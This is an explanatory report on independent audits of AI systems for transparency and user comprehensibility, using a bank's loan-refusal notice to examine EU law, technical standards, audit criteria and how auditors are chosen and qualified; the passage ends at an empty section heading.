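# Independent audits of AI systems for transparency and user comprehensibility: methods and limits

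## What an independent audit is, and what transparency and comprehensibility mean

An independent audit of an AI system is a structured check of the system against stated criteria by a party that neither built it nor runs it. The auditor gathers evidence, compares it with the criteria and reports a conclusion that others can rely on. The practice developed in company accounting. In 1844 the British Parliament began to require company directors to give investors audited financial statements, since investors could not practically inspect the books themselves. Someone whose loan request passes through an AI system similarly sees the outcome but cannot inspect what produced it.

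AI audits cover many subjects, including bias and security. Audits for transparency and comprehensibility examine whether the organisation behind a system is open about how the system works, and whether people can understand what the organisation tells them.

An example helps keep the terms apart. A bank uses an AI system to decide on personal loans. A woman who earns €2,400 a month and pays €1,100 of it towards existing debts applies for €5,000. The system scores her below the bank's cut-off, so the bank refuses the loan and sends her an automatic notice, which gives as the reason that her debt payments are too high for her income.

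### The parts of an audit

Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically of compliance with standards fixed in advance. Accountants' international standard for checking things other than past financial accounts, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (Malaysian Institute of Accountants, 2022), distinguishes the practitioner who does the work, the responsible party who answers for the thing being examined, and the intended users of the report. If an outside firm audits the loan system, the firm is the auditor and the bank is the auditee. The intended users might be the bank's board, a regulator or the applicants, and a report that satisfies a regulator may mean nothing to an applicant. Audit regimes need rules on independence because the auditee usually hires and pays the auditor.

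Audit criteria are the standards an auditor judges against. Without suitable criteria, readers will each interpret the conclusion in their own way. The accountants' standard gives the example of customer satisfaction. One evaluator might count complaints resolved to the customer's satisfaction, while another might count repeat purchases within three months, and they can get different results for the same company. "A clear notice" has the same problem. One auditor could take it to mean short sentences and common words, and another could take it to mean that four in five applicants can say why the bank refused them. The same notice might meet the first criterion but not the second.

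Evidence is whatever the auditor uses to support the conclusion, including documents, data, interviews and test results. The auditor needs enough evidence, of good enough quality. The conclusion is called the audit opinion. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms and search engines. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) governs those audits and requires the auditor's conclusion on each obligation to be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". An auditor who cannot get the evidence needed to decide on a point can issue a disclaimer, a statement that no conclusion was possible.

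An audit usually follows a fixed order. *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms* (Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe, 2025) cites a sequence modelled on financial audits, in which the auditor settles the scope, obtains the auditee's documents and compares them with the requirements, verifies the evidence, and then publishes a report with an opinion. Audits differ most in how they verify the evidence. In this sequence, verification can consist of interviewing staff and reviewing tests that the auditee ran itself, so an auditor can complete every step without operating the system.

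### What else people call an audit

Writers on AI use the word "audit" loosely. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) uses aviation as its benchmark. Aviation audits have an independent external auditor, a traceable process that follows a standard, and evidence gathered at the same level as the requirement, so a claim about a whole aircraft needs a test of the whole aircraft. Work called AI auditing often fails to meet these conditions, including independence. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents for AI audits that look beyond the model to the wider system, and kept 58. Nearly two-thirds of those proposed an audit method rather than applying an existing one.

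"Assurance" is also used inconsistently. In accounting it means the confidence that an audit gives its readers, which is the more useful sense. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) instead uses "audit" only for tests of the technology and "assurance" for those tests combined with a review of the process behind them, partly because "audit" sounds punitive.

Three related activities are easy to confuse with an independent audit. One is an internal review, such as the bank's own staff checking the loan notices. It can be thorough, and insiders may see things that an outsider would miss, but Verma and colleagues point out that organisations rarely share the results with outsiders. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, suggests that "evaluation" is the better word when the product team does the checking.

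A model evaluation measures some property of a system, such as how often the loan model wrongly predicts default. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, which measures or characterises something, from verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true. The paper is about companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, but its terms also apply to a bank. An audit may use both evaluation and verification, and adds a qualified outsider who compares the results with a standard and signs a conclusion. If the error rate is 6%, for example, someone still has to decide whether that is acceptable.

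A regulator investigates using legal powers, such as a data protection authority's power to demand information and to order a company to hand it over to a customer. An auditor works under a contract and can only report. The European Commission describes the DSA audits as one of several sources regulators can use, so a positive audit opinion does not settle whether a platform has obeyed the law.

### Four questions about one notice

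An auditor who looks at the bank's refusal notice can ask four different things:

- Does the notice exist, with the required contents?
- Is the reason in it true?
- Does the applicant understand it?
- Can she do anything with it?

Whether the notice exists is a matter of transparency, meaning disclosure of what a system is, what it does and how it reaches its outputs. Transparency is related to explainability, the ability to give reasons for particular outputs, but the boundary between the two is not settled. Brand and colleagues note that "transparency" in an audit framework may mean documentation for users or some insight into the system's logic. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets a deliberately low standard for having an explanation. A system meets it by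 supplying some evidence or reason for its output, whether or not the reason is correct or intelligible.

A document check is usually enough to answer this question. The auditor reads the bank's policy, pulls a sample of refusals from the records, looks for a notice in each file and interviews the staff who maintain the template. Of the four kinds of evidence, this costs the least to collect, but it does not help answer the other three questions.

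An explanation is faithful to the degree that the reason it gives matches what actually produced the output. Phillips and colleagues call this explanation accuracy and distinguish it from decision accuracy. The bank might be right to refuse the woman but wrong about why it did, or it might faithfully explain a bad decision.

Some explanations fail on this point. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after a credit-assessment company scored her automatically. The company told her the score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information was false, because it indicated that her credit standing was very good, while the actual profiling had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.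 A document check limited to whether she had received an explanation would have been passed.

An auditor can judge faithfulness partly by reading documents. The code that generates the notices may show, for instance, that it picks from a short list of stock phrases without using the score. Beyond that, the auditor needs a behavioural test, which means feeding the system inputs and observing its outputs. For the loan, the auditor could submit copies of the woman's application in which only the debt payments change, from €1,100 to €900, then €600, then nothing. A refusal even at zero suggests that the stated reason is not the real one, but doesn't prove it, since she may have failed on two counts, either of which was enough for a refusal. If changing only her postcode gets her the loan, the stated reason is at best secondary. This could happen without the bank lying, because its notice generator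 and scoring model may have become inconsistent over time.

Comprehensibility is how well the intended users understand what an organisation discloses or explains to them, so it can only be judged for a specified audience. Phillips and colleagues observe that readers differ in prior knowledge, that developers and end users want different things from an explanation, and that the same person's needs change with experience. Their example is a professor of neuroscience, who would explain a new finding differently to a colleague, an undergraduate and friends. The versions for non-specialists leave out detail, so making an explanation more comprehensible can make it less faithful.

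The Austrian case shows that material an expert could use to verify an explanation may be useless to the customer. The referring court had appointed an expert to say what the credit company must disclose. The expert's list included the mathematical formula, the value assigned to the customer on each factor and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. It also included a list of scores covering the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the accuracy of the rest. The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is a concise and intelligible enough explanation for the person concerned. An auditor's own understanding of a notice is therefore weak evidence that applicants understand it.

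The auditor needs a comprehension test here, in which readers show what they understood. The auditor recruits people who resemble the bank's applicants, gives them the notice, and asks why the bank refused and which of several changes would have altered the result. A second group reads a different notice for comparison. Asking people whether they found the notice clear doesn't measure understanding, since a reader can feel sure and be wrong. Checking the vocabulary is also a poor substitute. According to the International Plain Language Federation's *What is plain language?*, only 7% of the roughly 485 ideas in the international plain-language standard concern word choice, and the only way to be sure that a document works is to try it on its readers. If we apply the aviation rule about matching evidence to the level of the claim, a claim about what applicants understand needs evidence from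 applicants.

The Federation's definition of plain language also covers the last question, because it requires that readers can find what they need, understand it and use it. Using a refusal notice means contesting the decision or changing something and applying again. The Court of Justice of the European Union linked the right to an explanation to the ability to contest a decision, since a person who does not know the reasons for an automated decision cannot effectively challenge it. According to its press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could help to tell people how far different personal data would have led to a different result. The bank might tell the woman that it would have approved her loan if her debt payments had been below €700 a month.

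A loan applicant may understand her refusal notice completely and still be unable to act on it, because nobody answers appeals or because she cannot change the stated reason. To check for this, the auditor has to track over months how many people contest a refusal, how many refusals the bank reverses, and how many of those who bring their debts below the stated figure and reapply get the loan. These figures need careful interpretation because people who appeal or reapply probably differ from those who give up. But the auditor can use them to detect a false reason, which a comprehension test cannot do, and which may lead an applicant to spend a year paying down debts without improving her chances of getting the loan.

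### How much an opinion can promise

Auditors usually aim for reasonable assurance, which the European Commission defines as a high but not absolute level of assurance. According to the accountants' standard, assurance is not absolute because auditors test selectively, the auditee's internal controls have inherent limits, much of the evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive, and weighing it requires judgement. The standard also has a weaker grade, limited assurance, in which auditors do less work and report only that they found nothing to suggest a material misstatement.

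Selective testing is the easiest of these limits to quantify. Suppose that 5% of the bank's notices give a false reason and the auditor checks 60 at random. The chance that the sample contains no false notice is 0.95 to the power of 60, or a little under 5%, so the auditor will very probably catch the problem. If 1% of the notices are false, the chance of missing every one of them rises to about 55%. At a bank that refuses 100,000 people a year, a 1% rate means that 1,000 people receive a false explanation. The other limits cannot be calculated this way, and according to the accountants' standard, an auditor cannot ordinarily quantify the overall level of assurance.

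An audit opinion also applies to a past period. A DSA audit covers a defined period that begins where the previous one ended, and the auditor reports after it is over. The accounts for a past financial year don't change, but a bank may retrain its loan model the week after the auditor leaves. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and to withdraw the finding automatically when those conditions no longer apply.

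The answers to the four questions probably go out of date at different rates. Whether the bank sends notices changes only when somebody changes the procedure. Whether applicants understand the wording should stay the same as long as the wording and the applicants stay roughly the same. The answer about faithfulness is the most likely to go out of date, because retraining can change what drives the decisions without changing how the notices look.

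### What would show that audits work

A positive audit opinion is not itself evidence that audits make systems trustworthy, because the reliability of such opinions is in doubt. Researchers could get better evidence by checking auditors against a known answer, for example by planting false reasons in a test system and counting how many the auditors find. They could also give two auditors the same system and see whether they agree, but agreement alone would not be enough, since both might rely on the same misleading documents.

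It would also help to know whether systems improve after an audit on measures the auditor did not supply, such as how faithful the notices are, how many applicants can say why the bank refused them, and how many wrong refusals are corrected. Simply comparing audited and unaudited systems gives weak evidence, because organisations with good systems have the most reason to volunteer. Diakopoulos stresses that an audit only produces information that others must act on, so it also matters whether an audit label raises users' trust in good systems more than in bad ones. If it raises trust in both equally, people trust the bad systems more even though those systems are no more trustworthy.

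## What the written criteria ask auditors to check

Audit criteria for transparency come from laws, technical standards and voluntary checklists. Most list in some detail what an organisation has to disclose. They tend to use only a few adjectives to describe how understandable the disclosure should be, and the auditor or the auditee has to decide what those adjectives mean.

### Platform terms and recommender systems

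Audits under the Digital Services Act are compulsory, and Article 14 of the Act covers terms and conditions. The adopted text, published by the Council of the EU, requires providers to describe any restrictions they place on what users post and the tools they use to moderate content, including algorithmic decision-making and human review. They must also give the rules of their complaints procedure. This information must be in "clear, plain, intelligible, user-friendly and unambiguous language". Services used mainly by minors must explain their conditions in a way that minors can understand. The largest platforms must also give users a concise summary that mentions the available remedies. EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's legal database, lists the law as in force, and a correction from March 2026 did not affect the English text.

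An auditor can check the content required by Article 14 of the DSA item by item, but the language requirements are harder to check. Freshfields' *DSA decoded #7* (2025) notes that these requirements overlap and reads them together as meaning that the average user should readily comprehend the terms. It also notes that the DSA does not define which "main elements" belong in the summary. For minors, it advises writing for the youngest age that the service admits, which at least gives the auditor a specific audience to consider. Article 14 does not separately require the description of a platform's tools to be accurate, although a false description would hardly count as information about them.

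Article 27 covers recommender systems, the algorithms that choose and order what a platform's users see. Platforms must set out the "main parameters" of these systems in their terms and conditions, in plain and intelligible language, along with any options for changing them. The main parameters must include the criteria that matter most in deciding what the platform suggests, and the reasons for their relative importance. Freshfields gives watch history, time spent, location and user ratings as examples. Where users can choose between rankings, the platform must put the control in the part of the interface where the ranking happens.

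As written, Article 27 covers all four questions about a disclosure. The disclosure must state the parameters, these must be the ones that weigh most, the language must be intelligible, and users must have a control that lets them act on what they read. The claim that the stated parameters weigh most is factual, so an auditor could compare it with the model itself.

In practice, what auditors check depends on how "main parameters" is defined. *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) compares the first round of DSA audit reports on recommender systems, which can have hundreds of components. TikTok defined main parameters as "broad categories of signals", Snap defined them as the primary factors determining the output, and Google and X did not define them. Nearly every recommender system uses a broad category such as "your activity", so a disclosure that lists only such categories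 is almost certain to be accurate, and checking its accuracy achieves very little.

### The AI Act and the 2026 postponement

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that score loan applicants. The provider, the company that supplies such a system, must give instructions for use to the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires these instructions to be "concise, complete, correct and clear" and comprehensible to deployers. They must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight arrangements, among other things. The system must also be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately.

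Article 13 explicitly requires truth, through the word "correct", and ties understanding to use. But the listed items closest to explanation, such as the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, apply only "where applicable". Under the Act's more ambitious preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 72*, high-risk systems should be designed so that deployers can understand how they work and comprehend their strengths and limitations. An auditor who took that seriously would ask the bank's loan officers whether a risk of 0.18 on the screen means an 18% chance of default or a position on some internal scale.

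However, the instructions are meant for the bank, and Article 13 gives nothing directly to the woman whose loan the bank refused. Sometimes the bank also writes them. Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, an article from the accounting firm KPMG, describes a fictional lender, SmartLoan, that built its own scoring system. SmartLoan is both provider and deployer, so it writes the instructions for its own staff.

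Article 13 does not yet apply. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the AI Omnibus came into force on 27 July and delayed them (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay covers Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3 (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*), and Article 13 is in Section 2. Until the rules apply, an auditor can use Article 13 as a voluntary standard, but a bank that does not meet it is not breaking the law.

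Article 50 took effect as scheduled on 2 August 2026. It requires providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, and to mark AI-generated content in a form that machines can detect. Generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule. Deployers must tell people about emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, and must label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. People must receive this information in a "clear and distinguishable manner" by the first interaction or exposure.

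The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are not binding, but they give auditors more usable criteria than any of the other texts. Information is clear if the person concerned can notice, access and easily understand it, and distinguishable if people can easily tell it apart from its surroundings. A chatbot provider fails if it discloses the AI only in its terms and conditions. A notice that "Services on this website use AI" is too general, and "this system uses LLMs" names a technology without explaining what it means for the user. An auditor could open a hundred chat sessions, look for the notice before the first reply, and ask halfway through whether they are talking to a person, since under the guidelines providers should also disclose the AI whenever a user asks.

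Article 27 of the DSA requires platforms to set out their recommender parameters in their terms and conditions. The Commission rejects that location for disclosures under Article 50 of the AI Act because users often do not read such terms. The two laws do not contradict each other, since they serve different purposes and the Commission's guidelines exclude recommender systems from the duty to announce an AI interaction. But a platform can fully comply with Article 27 by publishing its explanation where the Commission expects few people to see it.

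Article 50 is also narrow, since it requires telling people that AI is involved but not why it reached a particular result. It probably doesn't cover the woman's loan, because the guidelines exclude background decision-support systems that people can't interact with, even if they see the output. As of December 2026, neither article entitles her to a reason for the refusal, so she has to rely on other rules, such as the data protection right in the Austrian credit case.

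### Standards and checklists

Organisations can also choose to have an auditor judge them against a published standard. The best known for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which covers AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. Under one of its controls, the organisation decides what information users need and provides it. The organisation can leave out a control if it justifies the omission.

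A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 concerns the organisation and its procedures. Compact notes that neither this standard nor ISO/IEC 42006, its companion for certification bodies, covers the assurance of individual AI systems, and that the two alone cannot provide the assurance the AI Act requires. A bank could in principle hold a valid certificate while its loan notices give false reasons for decisions.

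IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from the engineers' association IEEE, is about the system itself. It grades the transparency of autonomous systems separately for several audiences, including users, the general public and accident investigators. For users, the levels above zero run roughly as follows:

1. The user gets documentation with example scenarios and general principles of operation.
2. The user also gets interactive training material, for rehearsing situations.
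3. The user can ask the system why it did what it just did.
4. The user can ask what the system would do in a hypothetical situation.
5. The system explains its behaviour continuously and adapts the explanation to the user's needs.

The loan applicant would want level 4, because she could ask whether the bank would have approved her with debt payments of €700 a month. The standard's definition of transparency includes honesty and a form that is meaningful to the audience, but its levels depend on the kind of explanation a system offers. A system that answers hypothetical questions would have the feature that distinguishes level 4 from level 3, even if most applicants misread the answers.

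AI Verify is a testing framework and software toolkit that Singapore's government launched in 2022 and later extended to generative AI. It combines process checks, in which a company supplies documentary evidence that it followed a practice, with technical tests of the model. The process checks cover transparency, while a technical test for explainability estimates how much each input contributed to the model's outputs. That test would help an auditor find out whether debt payments drive the bank's refusals, but the auditor would still have to compare the result with the notice.

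The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, commissioned *Checklist for AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell, 2023) from an outside expert and published it. The checklist gives the expert's own views and predates the final AI Act. Its "Transparency" section contains nine questions for an inspector. Five ask whether the organisation has documented something, such as its data sources or the logic of its code. One asks whether the model is suitably simple and intelligible, and none asks whether the people affected understood what the organisation told them. The closest question, elsewhere in the checklist, is whether the organisation has a procedure for finding out how satisfied affected people are and what concerns they have.

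The checklist is better at testing whether information is true. It describes an optional "adversarial audit", in which the auditor collects evidence from outside, for example by creating fake profiles or interviewing users. This is partly to verify that the information the auditee supplied is complete and accurate. Galdon Clavell strongly recommends adversarial audits for high-risk systems.

### How much the criteria cover

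The table sorts the eight sets of criteria by the four questions.

| Criteria | Does it exist? | Is it true? | Do people understand it? | Can they use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA Article 14 | Listed contents and a summary | Implied | Five adjectives, plus a rule for minors | Complaints procedure, remedies |
| DSA Article 27 | Main parameters and reasons | Must be the most significant criteria | "Plain and intelligible language" | Control for changing the ranking |
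| AI Act Article 13 | Listed instructions | "Complete" and "correct" | "Comprehensible to deployers" | Deployers can interpret and use outputs |
| AI Act Article 50 | Notice or label by first contact | Only as to AI origin | "Clear and distinguishable" | Little |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Information the organisation considers necessary | Indirectly, through procedures | No measure | Channel for reporting harm |
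| IEEE 7001 | Documentation and training | Honesty is in the definition | Form meaningful to the audience | Questions about past and hypothetical actions |
| AI Verify | Documentary evidence | Technical test of what drives outputs | Process checks | Process checks |
| Galdon Clavell's checklist | Most transparency questions | Optional adversarial audit | Simplicity of the model | Redress and communication channels |

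Most of the eight criteria in the table mention understanding in some form, so critics who complain that such criteria only check whether a disclosure exists seem too harsh. They are right about evidence, however, because none of the eight sets a share of readers who must understand the disclosure. For checking whether a disclosure exists, the auditor usually gets an itemised list, and a missing item is easy to report and hard to dispute. An auditor with limited time will probably spend most of it on that list.

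According to Freshfields, the Commission's guidelines on protecting minors under the DSA describe an interactive quiz on the terms and conditions as good practice. This is the closest thing to a comprehension test, though it comes from a related rule. A platform that ran such a quiz would have data on what its young users understood, and an auditor could ask for the results. But platforms can skip the quiz because it is only good practice.

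### Three definitions of plain language

Article 27 does not define "plain and intelligible language", so several platforms supplied their own definitions for the first DSA audits. Chapman collected three of them. Pinterest defined it as text free of "acronyms or complex/technical terminology", Snap as "straightforward vocabulary and easy to perceive, understand, or interpret", and TikTok as text "written for a general audience with varying technical skill levels, inclusive of all users".

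Chapman calls the difference between them subtle, but they call for quite different evidence. Consider two invented disclosures for a video platform:

- **Disclosure A:** "We choose videos using your activity, details of each video and other signals, so that your feed stays relevant."
- **Disclosure B:** "A neural network estimates how likely you are to watch each video to the end. This counts for more than who you follow, because people often stop watching accounts they follow."

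Pinterest's definition is the easiest to apply, since an auditor needs little more than a list of forbidden words. Disclosure A passes on language, while Disclosure B fails because it uses "neural network", although a reader learns far more from B. A would still have problems under the rest of Article 27, since it gives no reasons for the relative importance of anything.

Snap's definition mentions understanding, so it could support a test on real users. But it does not specify whose understanding counts, so an auditor who found the text easy to read could pass it. Both disclosures would probably pass. If the auditor reads the "or" in the definition literally, text that is easy to perceive would also qualify, even if people misunderstood it.

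TikTok's definition is either the strictest or the loosest, depending on which phrase an auditor emphasizes. "Inclusive of all users" could rule out both disclosures, because some users of any large platform read poorly. But "written for" describes the writer's intent, so an auditor might ask only for a drafting brief that told the writer to address a general audience.

To turn any of these phrases into a test, someone has to specify who the readers are, what they should be able to do after reading, and how many of them must manage it. Suppose an auditor shows Disclosure B to 200 ordinary users and asks which of three actions would change their feed most: following ten new accounts, liking ten videos or watching ten cookery videos to the end. If 70% choose the last, that is well above the 33% that guessing would produce, with a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. The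 platform would comfortably pass if the required share were 60% and clearly fail if it were 80%, so the audit's conclusion depends heavily on who sets that share.

### Who sets the pass mark

At present, the audited company often decides how to interpret unclear requirements. According to Chapman, Ernst & Young wrote in its audit of Facebook that many obligations had to be supplemented by the platform's "own legal determination, benchmark and/or definition of ambiguous terms". The assurance report on Zalando, an online fashion retailer, makes the company responsible for interpreting requirements that allow several readings and for "developing benchmarks, as needed".

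There is a reasonable case for leaving the wording open, because AI systems and their users vary. Compact argues that auditors should tailor criteria to the system and its stakeholders, since explainability matters more in a system that affects people's rights than in one that entertains them. A notice for trained doctors should not have to meet a standard written for children. The European Commission also wants disclosures suited to their audience, partly because people stop noticing banners they see everywhere. A fixed rule could also be badly chosen. If the law required a certain readability score, which is typically based on word and sentence length, platforms could meet it with short sentences that explain nothing.

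Compact acknowledges that adaptable criteria can make audits inconsistent with one another. It suggests starting from recognised frameworks, being open about how the criteria were chosen and involving people from several disciplines. Its own example shows that this still leaves auditors much room to choose what to check. The article opens with an applicant who doesn't know why an AI system rejected her loan, then selects fairness, reliability and security to illustrate the use of criteria. An audit on those three alone would not show whether she understands the refusal.

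The objection to open wording is that an auditee can choose a definition it already meets. *Terms and Conditions of Online Platforms*, a thesis on the DSA, argues that platforms can keep overly complex contracts because Article 14 lacks specific, enforceable readability standards. Auditors don't have to accept the auditee's definition, since the accountants' assurance standard requires them to judge whether criteria are suitable. But rejecting that definition is difficult when the law offers no alternative.

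The case for flexibility seems sound for the text and its audience, but much weaker for letting the auditee decide what counts as evidence of understanding. A regulator could let each platform write its own explanations but require it to test them on a sample of its users, against a pass mark set by someone else. The cost is probably modest for companies of this size, which, as Chapman points out, already run regular user tests on design changes.

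Article 27 also requires the control for changing a recommender system to be "directly and easily accessible". Pinterest took this to mean an option that first appears as a pop-up and is available with one click, while Snap's definition referred only to tools available to all users. TikTok's definition is redacted in the public report, and flexibility doesn't explain why it should be secret. Readers can see the auditor's conclusion but can't tell what TikTok had to do to earn it.

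## How auditors are selected, qualified and paid

Most current rules let the auditee choose its auditor and require it to pay the fee. A platform that writes its own definition of "plain and intelligible language" therefore usually also chooses the auditor who will apply it. Lawmakers try to limit the resulting conflict of interest by excluding auditors who are too close to the auditee or lack the necessary skills, but the rules define closeness much more precisely than skill.

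### Who may audit

Article 37 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires platforms to pay for their yearly audits. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so in the 12 months after it. It cannot audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years, and its fee cannot depend on the result. It must also have technical competence, proven professional ethics and "proven expertise" in risk management. Article 37 does not require auditors to hold a licence.

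The platform has to check all this before it signs a contract. According to the European Commission's regulation on DSA audits, the proof can include certifications, earlier audits, practical experience of managing risks and academic publications. The supporting documents and the contract go into the audit report, so a regulator can review the choice afterwards. Several firms can share an audit. Each must be independent, but they can meet the expertise requirement jointly.

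Under the same regulation, many other services disqualify an auditor, including consultancy, training, software maintenance, subcontracted content moderation and one-off tests of a moderation system. However, the firm that audits the platform's financial accounts stays eligible. Ernst & Young, which audited Facebook under the DSA, also audits the accounts of Facebook's owner, Meta. Since the ban covers only services related to the audited matters, a firm could presumably also sell tax advice to a platform while auditing it.

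New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor, but the city's rules don't require the auditor to have any qualifications. Nobody who has ever helped to use, develop or distribute the tool can audit it, which is stricter than the DSA's 12-month restriction. But the ban on working for the employer or vendor, or having a financial interest in them, applies only during the audit, so an auditor could take a job with the vendor the day after it ends.

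The governor signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first US state law to mandate independent audits of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. From 2028, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety. The audit report must name the people involved and disclose any conflicts of interest they have.

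Bramwell (2026) writes in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the Illinois statute "describes a profession that does not exist". Its auditor clause contains no cooling-off period, no limit on consecutive years and no accreditation requirement. The Act also leaves "financial interest" undefined, so it is unclear whether a firm that earns most of its consulting income from one developer would qualify. It calls for audits to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but frontier AI has no such standards yet.

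### Which high-risk systems need no outside body

The EU's AI Act has the most demanding rules for assessors, but it doesn't require an outside assessor for most of the high-risk uses it lists. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Some of these checks involve a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to carry them out.

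According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, the provider of a biometric system such as facial recognition can choose between using a notified body and checking the system itself if it fully applies the technical standards the EU recognises. Otherwise it must use a notified body. For every other use listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring, hiring and school admissions, the provider checks its own system under the text adopted in 2024. AI built into products such as medical devices follows the procedure for the product, which often involves a notified body. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Omnibus, has since amended the Act.

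The bank's loan system therefore needs no outside assessor under the 2024 text, even once the high-risk rules apply. The bank, or the vendor that built the system, would review its own quality procedures and technical documentation and declare that they comply. If the bank decided that its instructions were "comprehensible to deployers", nobody outside would have to agree before the system went into use.

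When a notified body takes part, it must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It cannot sell consultancy that might compromise its judgement, and the national authority continues to monitor it. The provider still chooses among the approved bodies and pays the fee. But for biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, a public supervisory authority takes the place of the notified body. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) analyses how the choice of procedure changes the requirements that assessment bodies must meet, and finds regulatory blind spots.

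| | DSA | New York City | Illinois | AI Act notified bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Platform | Employer or vendor | Developer | Provider, with exceptions for some public bodies |
| Other work for the auditee | No related services for 12 months before and after | No role in the tool, ever; no job or financial interest during the audit | No financial interest in either direction | No conflicting consultancy; no part in design or marketing |
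| Limit on consecutive years | 10 | None | None | None |
| Fee that depends on the result | Banned | No rule | Banned | General duty of impartiality |
| Who checks the auditor's skill beforehand | Platform | Nobody | Developer | National authority |

The regime in the last column is the only one in which someone other than the auditee checks the auditor's competence in advance. None of the four regimes requires an auditor to know how to test what users understand. The DSA rules come closest, because the European Commission mentions expertise in recommender systems and their effects, and says that audits of the duty to protect minors should rest on a sufficient understanding of how minors use the service. Firms can pool their expertise, so a platform could hire a specialist in user research as part of the audit team, but it doesn't have to.

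### Accreditation

Accreditation is one way to have someone other than the auditee check an auditor's competence. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, assesses certification bodies, which then audit companies and issue certificates to those that pass. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for certification bodies that audit AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. It adds AI-specific requirements, such as what auditors must know about AI, to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems.

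The general standard states that certification bodies are paid by the clients they certify and that this is a potential threat to their impartiality. It forbids them to sell consultancy on management systems. A body that has carried out a client's internal audits must wait at least two years before certifying the same management system, which is twice the DSA's period. Accreditation bodies review paperwork and also send staff to watch certification auditors at work.

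Accreditation doesn't widen what the certificate covers, which is the organisation's procedures. Unless the bank's procedures called for evidence that applicants understand the notice, an accredited auditor wouldn't look for it. Accreditation is also generally voluntary, and a certificate from an unaccredited body can look much the same to a customer.

### Credentials for individual auditors

In 2025, ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, launched a credential called Advanced in AI Audit. Candidates must already hold a recognised audit or accounting qualification. The exam covers AI governance and risk, AI operations, and auditing tools and techniques. The credential is a reasonable way to teach experienced auditors about AI, but a candidate can pass the exam without showing that they can find a false explanation in a working system.

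ForHumanity, a US-based non-profit, writes audit criteria for AI systems and trains and examines people on them. Auditors can qualify for a particular scheme, such as one based on a data protection law. The exam usefully shows that they know the criteria they will apply, but the quality of those criteria limits the credential's value. The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, a community of practice, is at an earlier stage. It aims to organise the profession, promote auditing standards and certify good practice.

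In its September 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance, the UK government proposed to bring professional bodies together to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and to work towards certifying or registering individual practitioners. It judged that accrediting assurance firms would be premature while standards for AI assurance were still developing. This is probably the right order, since an accreditor needs an agreed description of good work before it can recognise who does it.

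None of these schemes treats measuring user understanding as a separate skill, though it is harder than it may seem. Suppose an auditor shows the bank's notice to 40 people and 24 of them can say why the bank refused the loan. The result is 60%, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 45% to 75%. If the 40 were trainees at the audit firm, the result would be weak evidence of how well loan applicants understand the notice. The auditor also needs questions that readers can't answer by guessing or by copying a phrase from the notice.

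Usability researchers, survey designers and plain-language specialists already know how to test whether people understand what they read. The UK's skills framework and any of the exams could easily include this skill. It is probably missing because the first AI auditors came from accountancy, information security and computer science, where the evidence is in records and systems rather than in what members of the public understand from a page.

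### How often the auditor is an outsider

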